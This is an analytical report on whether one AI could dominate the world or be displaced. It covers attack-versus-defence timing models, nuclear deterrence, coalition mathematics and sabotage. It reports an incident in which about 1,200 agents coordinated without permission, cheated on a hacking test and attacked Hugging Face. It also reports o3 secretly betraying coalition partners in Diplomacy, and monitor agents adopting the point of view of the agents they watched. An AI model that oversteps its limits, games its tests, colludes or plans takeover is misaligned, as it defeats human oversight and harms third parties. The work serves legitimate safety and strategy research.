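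So far, money has also helped a challenger. Todd found that OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. If a company starts with a tenth of its rival's revenue and grows tenfold a year while the rival grows 3.5-fold, it overtakes the rival in a little over two years. Investors have reason to back the second-placed company when they think the leader is overpriced, and chip makers would rather have several large customers than one.

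### The distance from an overwhelming lead

Current compute shares are far from the extreme case. If OpenAI started with 15 per cent of the world's compute, the top of its estimated range for the end of 2025, and quadrupled its compute every year while the world total tripled, it would reach 90 per cent in a little over six years. In that scenario, everyone else's compute would grow at a slower rate each year. If everyone else's compute instead tripled every year, OpenAI would need almost 14 years.

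The gap in ability is smaller still. In the extreme case, the leader has 9,000 times as much compute as each weaker system, but a three-month lead would make it 9,000 times as capable only if ability doubled every week. If progress is twice as fast as before, a three-month lead is worth about six months of progress at the old pace, compared with about four years for OpenBrain's lead in *AI 2027*.

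It is unclear how large a lead would be overwhelming. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI advancing through numbered levels and suggest that an actor at level 30 might dominate one at level 15, even though no single step would be decisive. If they are right, a leader needs to stay ahead through many rounds of copying and theft. But dominance might not require a wide lead in everything. Hacking could disable a rival directly, and open-weight models are further behind in hacking than in their general scores.

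## Whether the leader could disable its rivals before they can defend themselves

An AI with a lead of a few months can disable its rivals only if it can attack before they are ready to defend themselves. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use this idea in a short calculation in their draft paper on how likely it is that one AI will shape the future alone. They assume that the first powerful AI starts preparing an attack on its rivals as soon as it can and that the second starts preparing a defence as soon as it can, so the outcome depends on which finishes first.

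### The lag-attack-defence model

The model has four durations. *Takeoff time* runs from an AI's creation until it is acting freely and can plan an attack or a defence. *Attack time* and *defence time* are how long it then takes to prepare the attack or the defence. *Lag* is how much later the second AI's takeoff starts than the first's.

If the leader's takeoff starts on day 0, its attack is ready after takeoff time plus attack time. The follower's defence is ready after lag plus takeoff time plus defence time. Takeoff time appears in both sums, so it cancels, and the leader wins if

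attack time < defence time + lag.

A takeoff that lasts a week therefore produces the same winner as one that lasts ten years, provided the other three durations stay the same. Bostrom reached a different conclusion. He imagined an AI that takes a year to go from human level to strong superintelligence, with nine months of slow progress followed by three of fast progress, and a rival six months behind. The leader finishes three months before the rival reaches the fast stretch, which Bostrom thought would give it a decisive strategic advantage. In the lag-attack-defence model, that gap in capability matters only if it changes how long an attack or a defence takes. It probably would, since a far more capable AI should be able to prepare an attack sooner.

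The cancellation also requires both AIs to take off equally fast. If the follower copied the leader's methods and took off ten days faster, that would have the same effect as cutting the lag by ten days.

The inequality favours the attacker. A follower that can prepare a defence as fast as the leader can prepare an attack still loses, because it starts later. The leader is certain to win if either the lag or the defence time is longer than the attack time. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's example, someone who expects a lag of months, an attack that takes days, and a defence that takes half as long as the attack might put a probability of 92 per cent on combinations of these times in which the leader is certain to win.

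For a more precise answer, they treat the three durations as normally distributed. The table gives the means in days, with standard deviations in brackets. The top and bottom rows are their own examples, and the middle row applies the same method to a closer race.

| Lag | Attack time | Defence time | Chance that the leader wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (3) | 6 (1) | 3 (1) | almost 1 |
| 15 (3) | 20 (3) | 3 (1) | 0.32 |
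| 15 (3) | 30 (3) | 3 (1) | 0.003 |

In the middle row, the follower is ready after 18 days on average and the leader after 20. The difference between their times has a standard deviation of 4.4 days (the square root of 3² + 3² + 1²), so the leader still finishes first about a third of the time. If it could cut its attack time to 15 days, it would finish first three times out of four.

The confident answers depend on knowing the durations to within a few days, and nobody knows them that precisely. If the lag and the attack time in the bottom row each had a standard deviation of 10 days, the leader's chance of success would rise from 0.003 to about 0.2.

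### Whether an attack is worth the risk

In the simple model the leader attacks automatically. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein then let it choose, by comparing the expected value of attacking with the value of leaving its rival alone. It attacks if its chance of success is greater than

(value of peace − value of failure) / (value of victory − value of failure).

Suppose victory is worth 1 to the leader and peace 0.5. If a failed attack leaves it with 0.4, it needs about a 17 per cent chance of success for attacking to be better than peace. If failure leaves it with nothing, it needs 50 per cent, and if failure is a disaster worth −9, it needs 95 per cent.

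Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think victory would usually be worth far more than peace, because a rival left alone may interfere with the leader's plans or overtake it. They therefore expect leaders to attack unless failure carries a heavy penalty. Their claim that victory is worth far more than peace is less convincing when the leader already has most of the world's compute and little left to win. An undefended follower may lose everything, so it should defend itself even if it has only a small chance of finishing its defenses in time.

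The next version lets both AIs attack, defend or pursue their other goals. A follower's attack succeeds only if the lag plus the attack time is less than the leader's defence time. If the lag is 15 days and an attack takes 20, the attack would fail unless the leader took more than 35 days to defend itself, so the follower has little reason to try. Defending is the safer option for the leader, but Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think it would still prefer to attack, because a failed attack would leave it about as well off as a successful defence. That is true only if nobody punishes the leader for the failed attack.

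An AI may not know whether it is ahead, especially if developers keep their best models private. Suppose it knows the gap is six months but thinks it is equally likely to be ahead or behind, and that attack and defence each take a month. Its attack will succeed if it is ahead, but if it is behind, its rival has had six months to prepare. Its chance of success is therefore at most 50 per cent, and there is an even chance that a stronger rival will strike first, so defending looks more attractive. Political scientists more often see uncertainty as a cause of war, because two sides that disagree about their strength find it harder to strike a bargain. Bargains are impossible in this model, so uncertainty about who leads only makes an attack less attractive.

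Extra rivals also discourage attack. If the leader must defeat five rivals and each attack independently has a 0.9 chance of success, the chance that all five succeed is 0.59. Against the thousand weaker systems in the extreme case, even a 0.999 chance against each gives only a 0.37 chance of defeating them all. The leader would also have to divide its resources between the attacks, which would slow each one. But the attacks may not be independent. If all five rivals relied on the same flawed software, one method might defeat all of them or none, and the leader's chance would stay at 0.9.

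These results depend heavily on the assumptions that a successful attack disables a rival permanently and that a completed defence protects against every later attack. If each side instead had to start again whenever the technology changed, the leader would get more chances to win. If the race in the middle row were run five times, the leader would win at least once with probability about 0.86.

The model also leaves out luck and relative strength, so an attack's success depends only on whether it comes before the defence is ready. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that the pace of takeoff would matter again if success depended on how capable each side was. They based their model of conflict on cybersecurity, but they think a fight between AIs and humanity would be more like a conventional war, which the model does not describe well.

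### What an attack would have to achieve

A rival AI's developer could restore the model from a backup after an attack. To disable the rival for good, the leader would therefore have to destroy the backups, take over the chips or stop people from using them, as well as breaking into a data centre. Past cyberattacks suggest that this would be difficult. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that few have had a very large effect, even in conflicts involving states with leading cyber capabilities. Severely damaging a chosen target seems hard even for a well-resourced state, though an AI might be much better at it than any state has been.

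Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect attackers to have the advantage when both sides spend little. Suppose a rival's software has 100 flaws, and the attacker and the defender each find one at random. The chance that they find the same one is 1 per cent, so the attacker almost always gets in. If the defender has found and fixed 95 of the flaws, an attacker who finds one has a 5 per cent chance of an opening, and one who finds ten has a 42 per cent chance. The defender is safe only once it has fixed nearly everything, but a defender that has the resources to do so ends up with the advantage.

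AI could make defence faster. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest giving defenders a head start with automated tools that detect and patch flaws. In the middle row of the table, a head start of two days would cut the leader's chance from 0.32 to about 0.18. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think a leading AI project might use so many AIs to fix bugs that even a well-resourced state would struggle to break in. But after a flaw is found, someone still has to write, test and install a patch, so defence time could be long even if an AI found every flaw within hours.

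AI could also speed up attacks, and nobody yet knows whether attackers or defenders will gain more. A dominant AI might find security flaws that nobody else would discover for months, since open-weight models already lag further behind the leading models in hacking than in general ability. Its rivals would presumably protect their model weights and backups better than most companies protect their email.

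A small lead might also be hard to turn into military power. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe on earlier general-purpose technologies, which suggests that armies probably won't turn AI advances into dominance quickly. Military strength depends largely on having many of the right weapons, such as drones, and robotics has progressed too slowly for AI to mass-produce them at short notice.

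A sudden burst of self-improvement might still give the leader a large enough lead. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* points out that the leader could then interfere with its rivals' AI projects while it built its industry and weapons. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that a state that raced ahead so fast might lose control of its own AI, and would then have no advantage to use. This is a good reason for a state not to race, but an AI that escaped control could still use the lead itself.

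### Nuclear weapons as a defence already in place

A state with nuclear weapons had its main defence long before the AI race began. If it can still retaliate after a surprise attack (a *second strike*), even a much stronger enemy has reason not to attack it. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) therefore consider whether advanced AI will break nuclear deterrence a more important question than who will develop it first.

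*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) describes a dilemma for advocates of racing to superintelligence. If deterrence survives, the winner of the race gets no decisive military advantage. If superintelligence could break deterrence, China and Russia would have reason to see an American project as a threat to their existence, and might start a war to stop it.

Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, think deterrence will probably survive. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, they described three ways to prevent a second strike. An attacker could destroy all the enemy's weapons at once, cut off the enemy's leaders from their forces, or shoot down the missiles the enemy fires back.

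To destroy all of a rival's nuclear forces at once, an attacker would have to find every submarine and every missile truck. If there were 110 such targets and the attacker had an independent 99 per cent chance of destroying each, there would still be a 67 per cent chance that at least one survived. A single submarine can carry up to 200 warheads. As *A Stable Nuclear Future* (2019) points out, even a low probability that one weapon will survive may be enough to deter an attack.

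AI could help an attacker find its targets by combining data from many sensors and narrowing the area to search. Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect the defender to respond with decoys, netting over roads and faster trucks, none of which requires equally advanced AI. Edward Geist of RAND has argued that AI could make military deception more effective, and that some search problems may be too hard even for a very advanced system. The attacker could never rehearse the whole operation against the real targets, so its leaders would have to rely on an untested prediction that it would work.

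Severing communications might only delay retaliation. Some command bunkers lie 700 metres underground, and British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions in case an attack destroys the country. During the Cold War the Soviet Union built Perimeter, also called Dead Hand, to retaliate automatically if its leaders were dead. Cyberattacks are the hardest part to assess, because outsiders don't know how vulnerable the command networks are.

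The United States has discussed spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a missile defence system that might stop North Korea's long-range missiles but could not stop Russia's. A state that expected its missiles to fail could instead deliver weapons by sea or smuggle them in.

People disagree about whether an attacker needs complete success. Many academics consider any large nuclear exchange unwinnable, because even a tenth of Russia's arsenal would devastate the United States. American policy has long put more weight on limiting damage, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. If AI could reduce a retaliatory strike from 300 warheads to five, some leaders might be more willing to attack, or at least to threaten an attack.

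### Whether AI could make a first strike affordable

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) makes the most detailed case that deterrence might fail. Pimpale thinks a disarming strike has always been physically possible but far too expensive. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, for example, the side building missiles has the advantage. He expects AI to cut the cost of developing and making military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s, and only the country with the best AI would benefit fully. That country could then afford huge networks of satellites, underwater drones and space-based interceptors. More accurate weapons with smaller warheads might also cut the death toll of a first strike from tens of millions to tens of thousands, which would weaken the moral taboo against striking first.

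Pimpale's figures support a smaller fall in costs than his conclusion requires. The two rocket companies whose accounts he uses spend 28 to 48 per cent of their money on research and development and another 21 to 22 per cent on administration and sales. If AI did all of this work for free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. A tenfold fall would also require much cheaper manufacturing and parts. Pimpale argues that this is plausible, because research and testing account for most of the price of some components. But in his example of an interceptor becoming cheaper than the missile it stops, the interceptor's cost falls a hundredfold, to $100,000. A tenfold fall would only make it as expensive as the missile.

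A much richer country might be able to afford enough interceptors even if each one cost as much as the missile it stopped. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, and rapid growth driven by AI could widen the gap. An attacker that had already destroyed most of the enemy's missiles would also need far fewer interceptors.

Much would then depend on timing, as in the lag-attack-defence model. Attack time is how long the leader takes to build the satellites and interceptors, and defence time is how long the rival takes to repair its deterrent after noticing the threat. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* cites an official American estimate, which it calls generous, that the Golden Dome missile shield would take three years to build. If a rival noticed after six months and needed a year to add decoys and hide its launchers, it would be ready 18 months before the shield.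 New submarines would come far too late. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that construction of the first American Columbia-class submarine formally began in 2020 and should finish in 2031. If AI greatly accelerated weapons research, defences that took a decade to change might never catch up.

A rival must also notice that it is in danger. It can see thousands of new satellites, but not a better program for analysing the images a government already has. Winter-Levy sees this as one way a sudden advance could open a *window of vulnerability*. The US Navy's tracking of Soviet submarines from the 1960s to the 1980s is a partial precedent. The Navy was better at this than people commonly acknowledge, partly because the Soviet Union was slow to adapt, but it was never good enough for a disarming strike. Even after a sudden breakthrough, a government would need time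 to test the system and plan an operation with no room for error.

One response is to prepare before the danger is obvious. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making the AI ecosystem resilient enough to deter AI-fuelled conflict. They took the idea from the Cold War, when greater resilience stabilised the nuclear rivalry.

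Fear of losing a deterrent could be dangerous even if the deterrent still worked. Pimpale expects threatened states to build more weapons and rely more on *launch on warning*, firing before an incoming missile has landed. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) raises the related concern that governments with less time to decide might leave the launch decision to AI.

### Domination without a first strike

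Nuclear weapons might protect a country from attack but not preserve its influence. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* suggests that a leader with a huge industrial advantage could make a series of small demands, none worth a nuclear war. On this view, the United States probably could not disarm China, which has its own AI industry and could keep improving its deterrent. Russia has a large arsenal but little prospect of competing in AI, so its economy and conventional forces might become obsolete. Smaller nuclear powers would be easier to disarm or pressure.

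Winter-Levy doubts that wealth gives a country so much control. The United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic power, yet they cannot force it to give way on issues it cares about. This is strong evidence that a small arsenal can protect a regime's core interests, but weaker evidence that it would do so against a leader that could also influence the regime's decisions through AI-generated persuasion.

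Nuclear retaliation may also frighten an AI less than it frightens a government. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a first strike becomes worthwhile once the prize is worth more than

(*I* + (1 − *π*) × *D*) / *π*,

where *π* is the chance of success, *D* is the damage from retaliation and *I* is the cost of the attempt. With *π* at 0.9 and *I* at 1, a government that would suffer damage of 100 needs a prize worth more than 12.2. An AI that put its own loss at 1 would need a prize of only 1.2.

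A reader of *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* explained that an AI might lose little in a war because it could restore copies of itself from backups. It might therefore accept the destruction of 99 per cent of its own side if the remaining 1 per cent could rebuild without opposition. Rebuilding would require chips, electricity and factories that survived the war. As long as people run most of these, in places that missiles can reach, retaliation threatens an AI almost as much as it threatens people.

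## Whether many weaker systems could displace a dominant one

If a dominant AI leaves its rivals alone, or attacks them and fails, they may try to displace it. In the extreme case, the leader has 9,000 times the compute of each of its thousand rivals, so one acting alone has no real prospect of success. The leader still has nine times the compute of all thousand combined. The rivals' chances depend on how well many weak systems can substitute for one strong system, and on whether they would join forces.

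### What a compute advantage is worth

Board games give the clearest measurements. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 programs to play Hex, in which two players each try to connect opposite sides of a board. The programs learned by playing against themselves. A program with twice its opponent's compute won about two thirds of the time.

A simpler game gives the same result. Each player draws one random number for every unit of compute it has, and the highest number wins, so a player's chance of winning equals its share of all the numbers drawn. In the extreme case, one weaker system would beat the leader about once in 9,000 games, but the thousand together would win one game in ten. The Hex results are worse for the weaker side when the gap in compute is large. Ten times the compute added 500 points on the Elo scale, the rating system used in chess.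 If that trend held, the united rivals would win 6 per cent of games and a single rival about one in 88,000.

Extra search during play can partly replace training. In Hex, a program with a tenth of the training compute could keep up by searching about 15 times as much before each move. Extra compute also stopped helping once a program played perfectly, which on a nine-by-nine board took under three hours of training on one graphics card. Other researchers later found similar scaling in Connect Four and Pentago (*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, 2024). But a struggle over chips and power stations is not bounded like a board game, so weaker systems cannot count on reaching a point where more ability stops helping.

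### Blind spots in superhuman Go programs

A weak program can sometimes beat a much stronger one by exploiting a specific mistake the stronger one makes. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs solely to defeat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. Their best attacker used less than 14 per cent of KataGo's training compute and won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength.

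Human amateurs could beat the attacker at Go. It won against KataGo by getting the program to form a ring of stones and then capturing the ring, a threat KataGo did not detect. Human experts learned the method and used it to beat several superhuman programs.

The united rivals in the extreme case have about 11 per cent of the leader's compute, so they might be able to find a similar weakness in a dominant AI. But KataGo was unusually easy to study. The attacker practised against a frozen copy, could query that copy's network without limit, and faced no penalty for losing. A dominant AI could deny its rivals a copy, change its behaviour after the first surprise, and retaliate when an attack failed. With nine times its rivals' combined compute, it could also search for weaknesses in both its own system and theirs.

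A blind spot can be hard to fix even after it is found. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first was the one KataGo's developer had already adopted, adding examples of the attack to its training, but a new attacker trained with 6 per cent of KataGo's compute still won 91 per cent of games with a different trick. The second, nine alternating rounds of attack and defence, produced a version that beat most earlier attackers, but a new attacker with less than 5 per cent of that version's compute won 81 per cent of games against it. The third, a different type of neural network, didn't help either. The defended programs were harder to beat when they searched more before each move, so a leader with spare compute would have some protection.

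### When a team can match a stronger model

The weaker AIs could pool their chips to train one large model, but that would take time and trust. Otherwise they would have to work as a team. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared teams with single agents in 260 configurations at equal compute. The best teams did 81 per cent better than one agent on financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, while the worst did 70 per cent worse on planning tasks, where each step depends on the last. Adding agents tended to reduce performance once a single agent could complete more than about 45 per cent of the tasks.

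Studies that favour teams of models often give them more compute. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, examined nine studies and found that teams scored 4.2 percentage points lower, on average, than a single model that had a similar budget or could answer several times. In one study, a model answering once scored 67.0 per cent, five copies that debated scored 71.5 per cent, and five copies that only voted scored 74.7 per cent. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, also found that single agents matched or beat teams when both could do the same amount of thinking.

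However, some evidence suggests that combining different models helps. At comparable compute, *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) reports 68.7 per cent for repeated answers from one model, 70.0 per cent for debate and 71.4 per cent for a system that combined several models. Teams should do best when their members know different things, and independent AIs would presumably know more between them than the same number of copies of one AI. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that messages cannot add information if every agent starts with the same evidence, though discussion may still help agents use that evidence.

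Displacing a leader would require weak models to outperform a strong one, and the results on this are more encouraging. *Diversity over Scale* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) tested five small models, each with 8 to 12 billion parameters, working together on 22 machine-learning competitions. In every round each model wrote a program, an automatic scorer picked the best, and all five then tried to improve it. The final programs typically had 16.7 per cent less error than those of a 70-billion-parameter model, but 7.1 per cent more than those of a 122-billion-parameter model. When the task was instead to speed up a piece of code, none of the five made real progress alone, but together they cut the running time by 8 to 11 per cent.

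The scorer matters a great deal because it lets a team keep one good idea and discard four bad ones. Without one, the weaker majority can outvote the member that is right. In *From Small to Large* (2026), twelve models voting on medical questions scored 88.0 per cent, while the best of them alone scored 88.3 per cent, and the vote cost ten times as much. A good coordinator may partly replace the scorer. In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026), Żywot, Chen and colleagues found that teams of small models could beat much larger ones on work that required many tools, and that the coordinating model's ability mattered most. But Kim and colleagues found that teams were poorly suited to such work, so the question remains open.

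Voting also fails when everyone makes the same mistake. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers and found that all of them failed on 5.2 per cent of a set of mathematics problems. An estimate based on the usual measure of how often pairs of models fail together was about 2.3 per cent. If only the dominant AI can solve a problem, a coalition cannot solve it by choosing among its members' answers, however many members it has. It would have to build on their partial answers, as the five small models did.

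Weaker systems may be closer to the leader at checking work than at inventing things. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) found that smaller open models with specialised prompts judged mathematical proofs about as well as frontier models. Skill at checking could help a coalition of weaker systems detect and repair sabotage, even if the coalition could not match the leader's attacks.

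### Fighting together or one at a time

During the First World War the British engineer Frederick Lanchester described how numbers affect a battle. Let *A* and *B* be the sizes of two forces, and *k* the rate at which each unit destroys enemy units. Then

d*A*/d*t* = −*kB* and d*B*/d*t* = −*kA*.

Under these equations, *A*² − *B*² stays constant until one side has nothing left, so a force's strength grows with the square of its size. This is Lanchester's *square law*.

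Suppose a leader has 45 per cent of all forces, five rivals have 11 per cent each, and all units are equally good. If the leader fights the rivals one at a time, it wins with about 38 of its 45 left (√(45² − 5 × 11²)). If the rivals unite, they win with about 32 of their combined 55 left (√(55² − 45²)).

| What the five rivals do | Who wins | Forces left |
|---|---|---|
| Fight one at a time | Leader | 38 |
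| Three fight together, then the other two | Leader | 21 |
| Four fight together, then the fifth | Fifth rival | 6 |
| All fight together | Rivals | 32 |
| Four fight together, the fifth helps the leader | Leader and fifth rival | 35 |

Uniting would help the weaker systems little against a leader with 90 per cent of the units. If the other 10 per cent attacked together, they would reduce the leader only to 89.4 per cent of the original total. To fight it to a draw, each of their units would have to be 81 times as effective as each of the leader's, because the leader has nine times as many and the law squares that ratio.

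The square law assumes that every unit can attack any enemy unit at any time. If units can only fight one against one, as in a narrow pass, each side loses units at the same rate and the difference *A* − *B* stays constant. The five rivals would then win even if they fought in turn, with 10 units left. Against a leader with 90 per cent of the units, they would need units nine times as effective, instead of 81 times.

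Neither version of the law of attrition describes a cyberattack well, because backups can replace deleted copies and a flaw that many systems share might disable all of them together. An attacker can also capture chips instead of destroying them, which strengthens the attacker as well as weakening the enemy. Neither version accounts for nuclear retaliation. The law fits best where each side has to wear down physical things that take time to replace, such as drones, power stations and chip factories.

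### Whether the weak would unite

In the example, the rivals can win only if enough of them fight at the same time, but each has a reason to let the others go first. If four attack and the fifth waits, the four are destroyed, the leader has about 9 left, and the fifth can finish it off and rule alone. If two wait, the leader beats the three that attack and then the two that waited. This is a *free-rider problem* because each rival benefits if the leader falls, whether or not it took part, and would rather leave the fighting to others.

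A rival could also join the leader. Together they would start with 56 against 44 and finish with about 35. If they shared the losses in proportion to their size, the ally would have about 7 left, slightly more than the 6 it would have after a victory by all five rivals. But it would then face a leader four times its size that no longer needed it. Joining the leader therefore makes sense mainly if the leader can make a binding promise, or if the coalition seems likely to fail anyway.

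The leader needs to win over only one of the five. If each rival had a 5 per cent chance of accepting a secret deal, the chance that at least one accepted would be 23 per cent, and the others might not find out until the fighting began. The state of Qin conquered its six main Chinese rivals one after another between 230 and 221 BC. The last, Qi, had stayed out of the fighting, and the historian Sima Qian reported that Qin had bribed Qi's officials.

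A more capable AI may be able to win allies while giving them little in return. *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) reports that stronger language models consistently got better results than weaker ones when they negotiated. But *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) found that how the gains were divided also depended heavily on which company had made each model, so greater capability doesn't guarantee a better deal.

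Weaker systems also have less reason to rebel if they expect the leader to leave them a reasonable share. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), one of four agents had power over a shared resource. When in charge in the most unequal version of the game, GPT-4o-mini took 95.5 per cent of what remained, while OpenAI's o3 took 20.5 per cent. A coalition would have much less to gain from displacing a leader that behaved like o3 than one that behaved like GPT-4o-mini.

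### How language models behave in conflicts

Few experiments test coalitions directly. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) calls analysis of the subject "conspicuously absent from the literature". The closest evidence comes from simpler games of war and peace.

In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had copies of the same model choose repeatedly between attacking and doing nothing. Any attack ended the game. A player did best by attacking while the others did nothing, second best if nobody attacked, third best if everyone attacked, and worst by doing nothing while someone else attacked. Chupilkin ran 320 games with GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini.

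| Version of the game | Games that ended in war |
|---|---|
| Two players | 65% |
| Three players | 81.3% |
| Two players who can send messages | 42.5% |
| Two players who know there are ten rounds | 100% |

Part of the increase with three players arises because one attacker is enough to start a war, and a third player adds another potential attacker. If each model had attacked independently and as often as before, this alone would have raised the rate of war to about 71 per cent. The rest of the increase suggests that the models became more aggressive. Sonnet changed most, from no wars with two players to wars in 30 per cent of games with three. The models' private reasoning also focused more on the danger that another player would strike first.

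Exchanging messages helped, even though promises weren't binding. One GPT-5 player proposed that anyone who wanted to attack should announce it a round in advance, which would have removed the fear of a surprise attack. Knowing which round was last had the opposite effect, because players reasoned that they would have no reason to hold back in that round, then applied the same reasoning to each earlier one. An alliance with a fixed end date might have the same problem.

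These results suggest that many AIs may not keep the peace by themselves. They do not show whether weak AIs would unite against a strong one, because the players were equally powerful, attacks had no particular target, and the rules did not allow alliances. Chupilkin leaves coalitions to future work.

In *AI Diplomacy* (2025), a project by the technology publication Every, seven language models played the board game Diplomacy as the great powers of Europe in 1901. They negotiated in public and private messages, then revealed their moves at the same time. The first to hold 18 of the 34 supply centres won. In one game, according to Every, Gemini 2.5 Pro looked likely to win as Germany. OpenAI's o3 organised a coalition to stop it but secretly protected Germany from elimination, then took the victory for itself. One game is only an anecdote, but it shows that a coalition can stop the front-runner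 and still produce a new winner that the other members did not want.

### The 1,200 agents that organised themselves

In July 2026 a large number of OpenAI's agents cooperated without permission. Two researchers from METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined the records (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). They report that OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill, each meant to work in isolation. Many of the tasks were impossible to complete in the required way. Some agents with such tasks looked for ways to cheat, discovered that they could leave messages for one another, and set up a message board.

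About 1,200 agents used the board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, mainly to learn how OpenAI would score the test. Many recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they wanted to help their peers and thought the findings would be useful to everyone.

The agents soon divided up the work. One with a large budget sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those sent while it was active. Agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances on the test but would give the group information. They agreed on signals for stopping or vetoing an action, and began signing messages cryptographically after others had impersonated them. Wijk and colleagues think the group achieved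 things that no single agent of similar ability could have, even with much more time.

This is strong evidence that large numbers of AI agents can organise themselves quickly without anyone planning it, but weaker evidence that rival AIs could. About 95 per cent of the agents were copies of one research model, they had similar problems, and OpenAI had trained them to collaborate in some situations. A thousand systems with different goals and makers would have more to disagree about.

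The group also had weaknesses that a coalition might share. Within hours the agents had found a way to produce correct answers to their tasks, but they believed that a second check would catch them. OpenAI was not using that check, so hundreds of agents spent days working from the same mistaken belief. Early on 12 July many agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running at the same moment, probably because something outside the group shut them down. Activity then fell sharply. A coalition could be stopped the same way if its opponent can switch off the machines it runs on.

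### Sabotage before dominance is complete

Rivals might have a better chance if they acted before the leader became dominant. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that if one state seemed close to sole control of superintelligence, others would sabotage its project, first with spying and covert cyberattacks and, if those failed, with strikes on data centres. They call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that expected sabotage would have less reason to try for a monopoly.

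Sabotage suits weaker parties because spoiling a training run takes less skill than building a better model, but it gets harder with time. If the leader held 90 per cent of the world's compute, saboteurs would have to disable 89 per cent of its chips to reduce it to the combined size of its rivals. They would also have to do this before the leader could spread copies of itself or strike first.

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold objected in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that states may not be able to see how close a rival is. A government can count data centres more easily than it can detect a better algorithm, so it may miss a real bid for dominance or attack because of an imagined one. Having more states watching makes a missed bid less likely but a mistaken attack more likely. If each of five states independently had a 50 per cent chance of noticing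 a real bid, at least one would notice it 97 per cent of the time. If each also had an independent 5 per cent chance per year of raising a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 23 per cent per year.

It is also unclear what should trigger an attack. Automated AI research is an obvious candidate, but automation is happening gradually, and no particular level of it marks when a lead becomes decisive. A state that waits for certainty may act too late, but attacking early risks starting a war over an ordinary software project.

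Even successful sabotage may only change who is in front. If it delays the leader by six months, a follower three months behind moves into first place and becomes the next target. Sabotage can keep any one system from dominating only if rivals are prepared to use it against every new leader, or if the threat of it persuades them all to accept limits.

### Displacement from within

The most powerful challenger to a dominant AI might be part of the same system. If copies of the leader developed different goals and split into two hostile blocs, the weaker systems could decide which bloc won. Suppose the blocs had 48 and 42 per cent of the world's compute, and the weaker systems had the other 10. If the weaker systems joined the smaller bloc, their side would have 52 per cent, and by the square law it would win with about 20 of that 52 left. The weaker systems could change the outcome of any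 split more even than 50 to 40, though they would still need to worry about what their new ally did next.

OpenAI's agents show how such a bloc could begin. Only a small fraction of the agents found the message board, but those that did quickly developed leaders, rules and projects without their operator's approval. But most were copies of one model, and they generally helped each other, so the episode is better evidence that copies can escape outside control than that they will turn on one another.

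A dominant AI could watch its copies for signs of disloyalty, but the watchers would probably be copies too. Wijk and colleagues faced a version of this problem. They had too many records to read themselves, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. The researchers noticed no deliberate deception but could not rule it out, and they found that their agents often adopted the point of view of those they were studying.

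Stealing the leading system's weights could also create a challenger as capable as the leader. But under the square law, equal quality is not enough when the other side can run nine times as many copies. The stolen system might also keep its original goals and side with the leader. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, for example, a stolen copy of Agent-4 continues to serve Agent-4's aims.

The thieves might gain more by using the stolen system as a practice opponent. The Go attackers needed a frozen copy of KataGo that they could query freely, and stolen weights would give rivals the same access to a dominant AI. But the leader could retrain itself after discovering the theft and keep the new version private, whereas KataGo's later attackers could practise against each retrained version.

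## Whether a dominant AI would build its own successor

A dominant AI that no rival can displace could still lose its position to a successor it builds. A more capable successor would help it achieve almost any goal, but only if the successor shared that goal. Before an AI can build more capable AIs that are aligned to itself, it has to solve what *Successor alignment* (elifland and niplav, Alignment Forum) calls the *successor alignment problem*. People face the same problem with AI, and it may be no easier for an AI.

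### Why an AI might not want to improve itself

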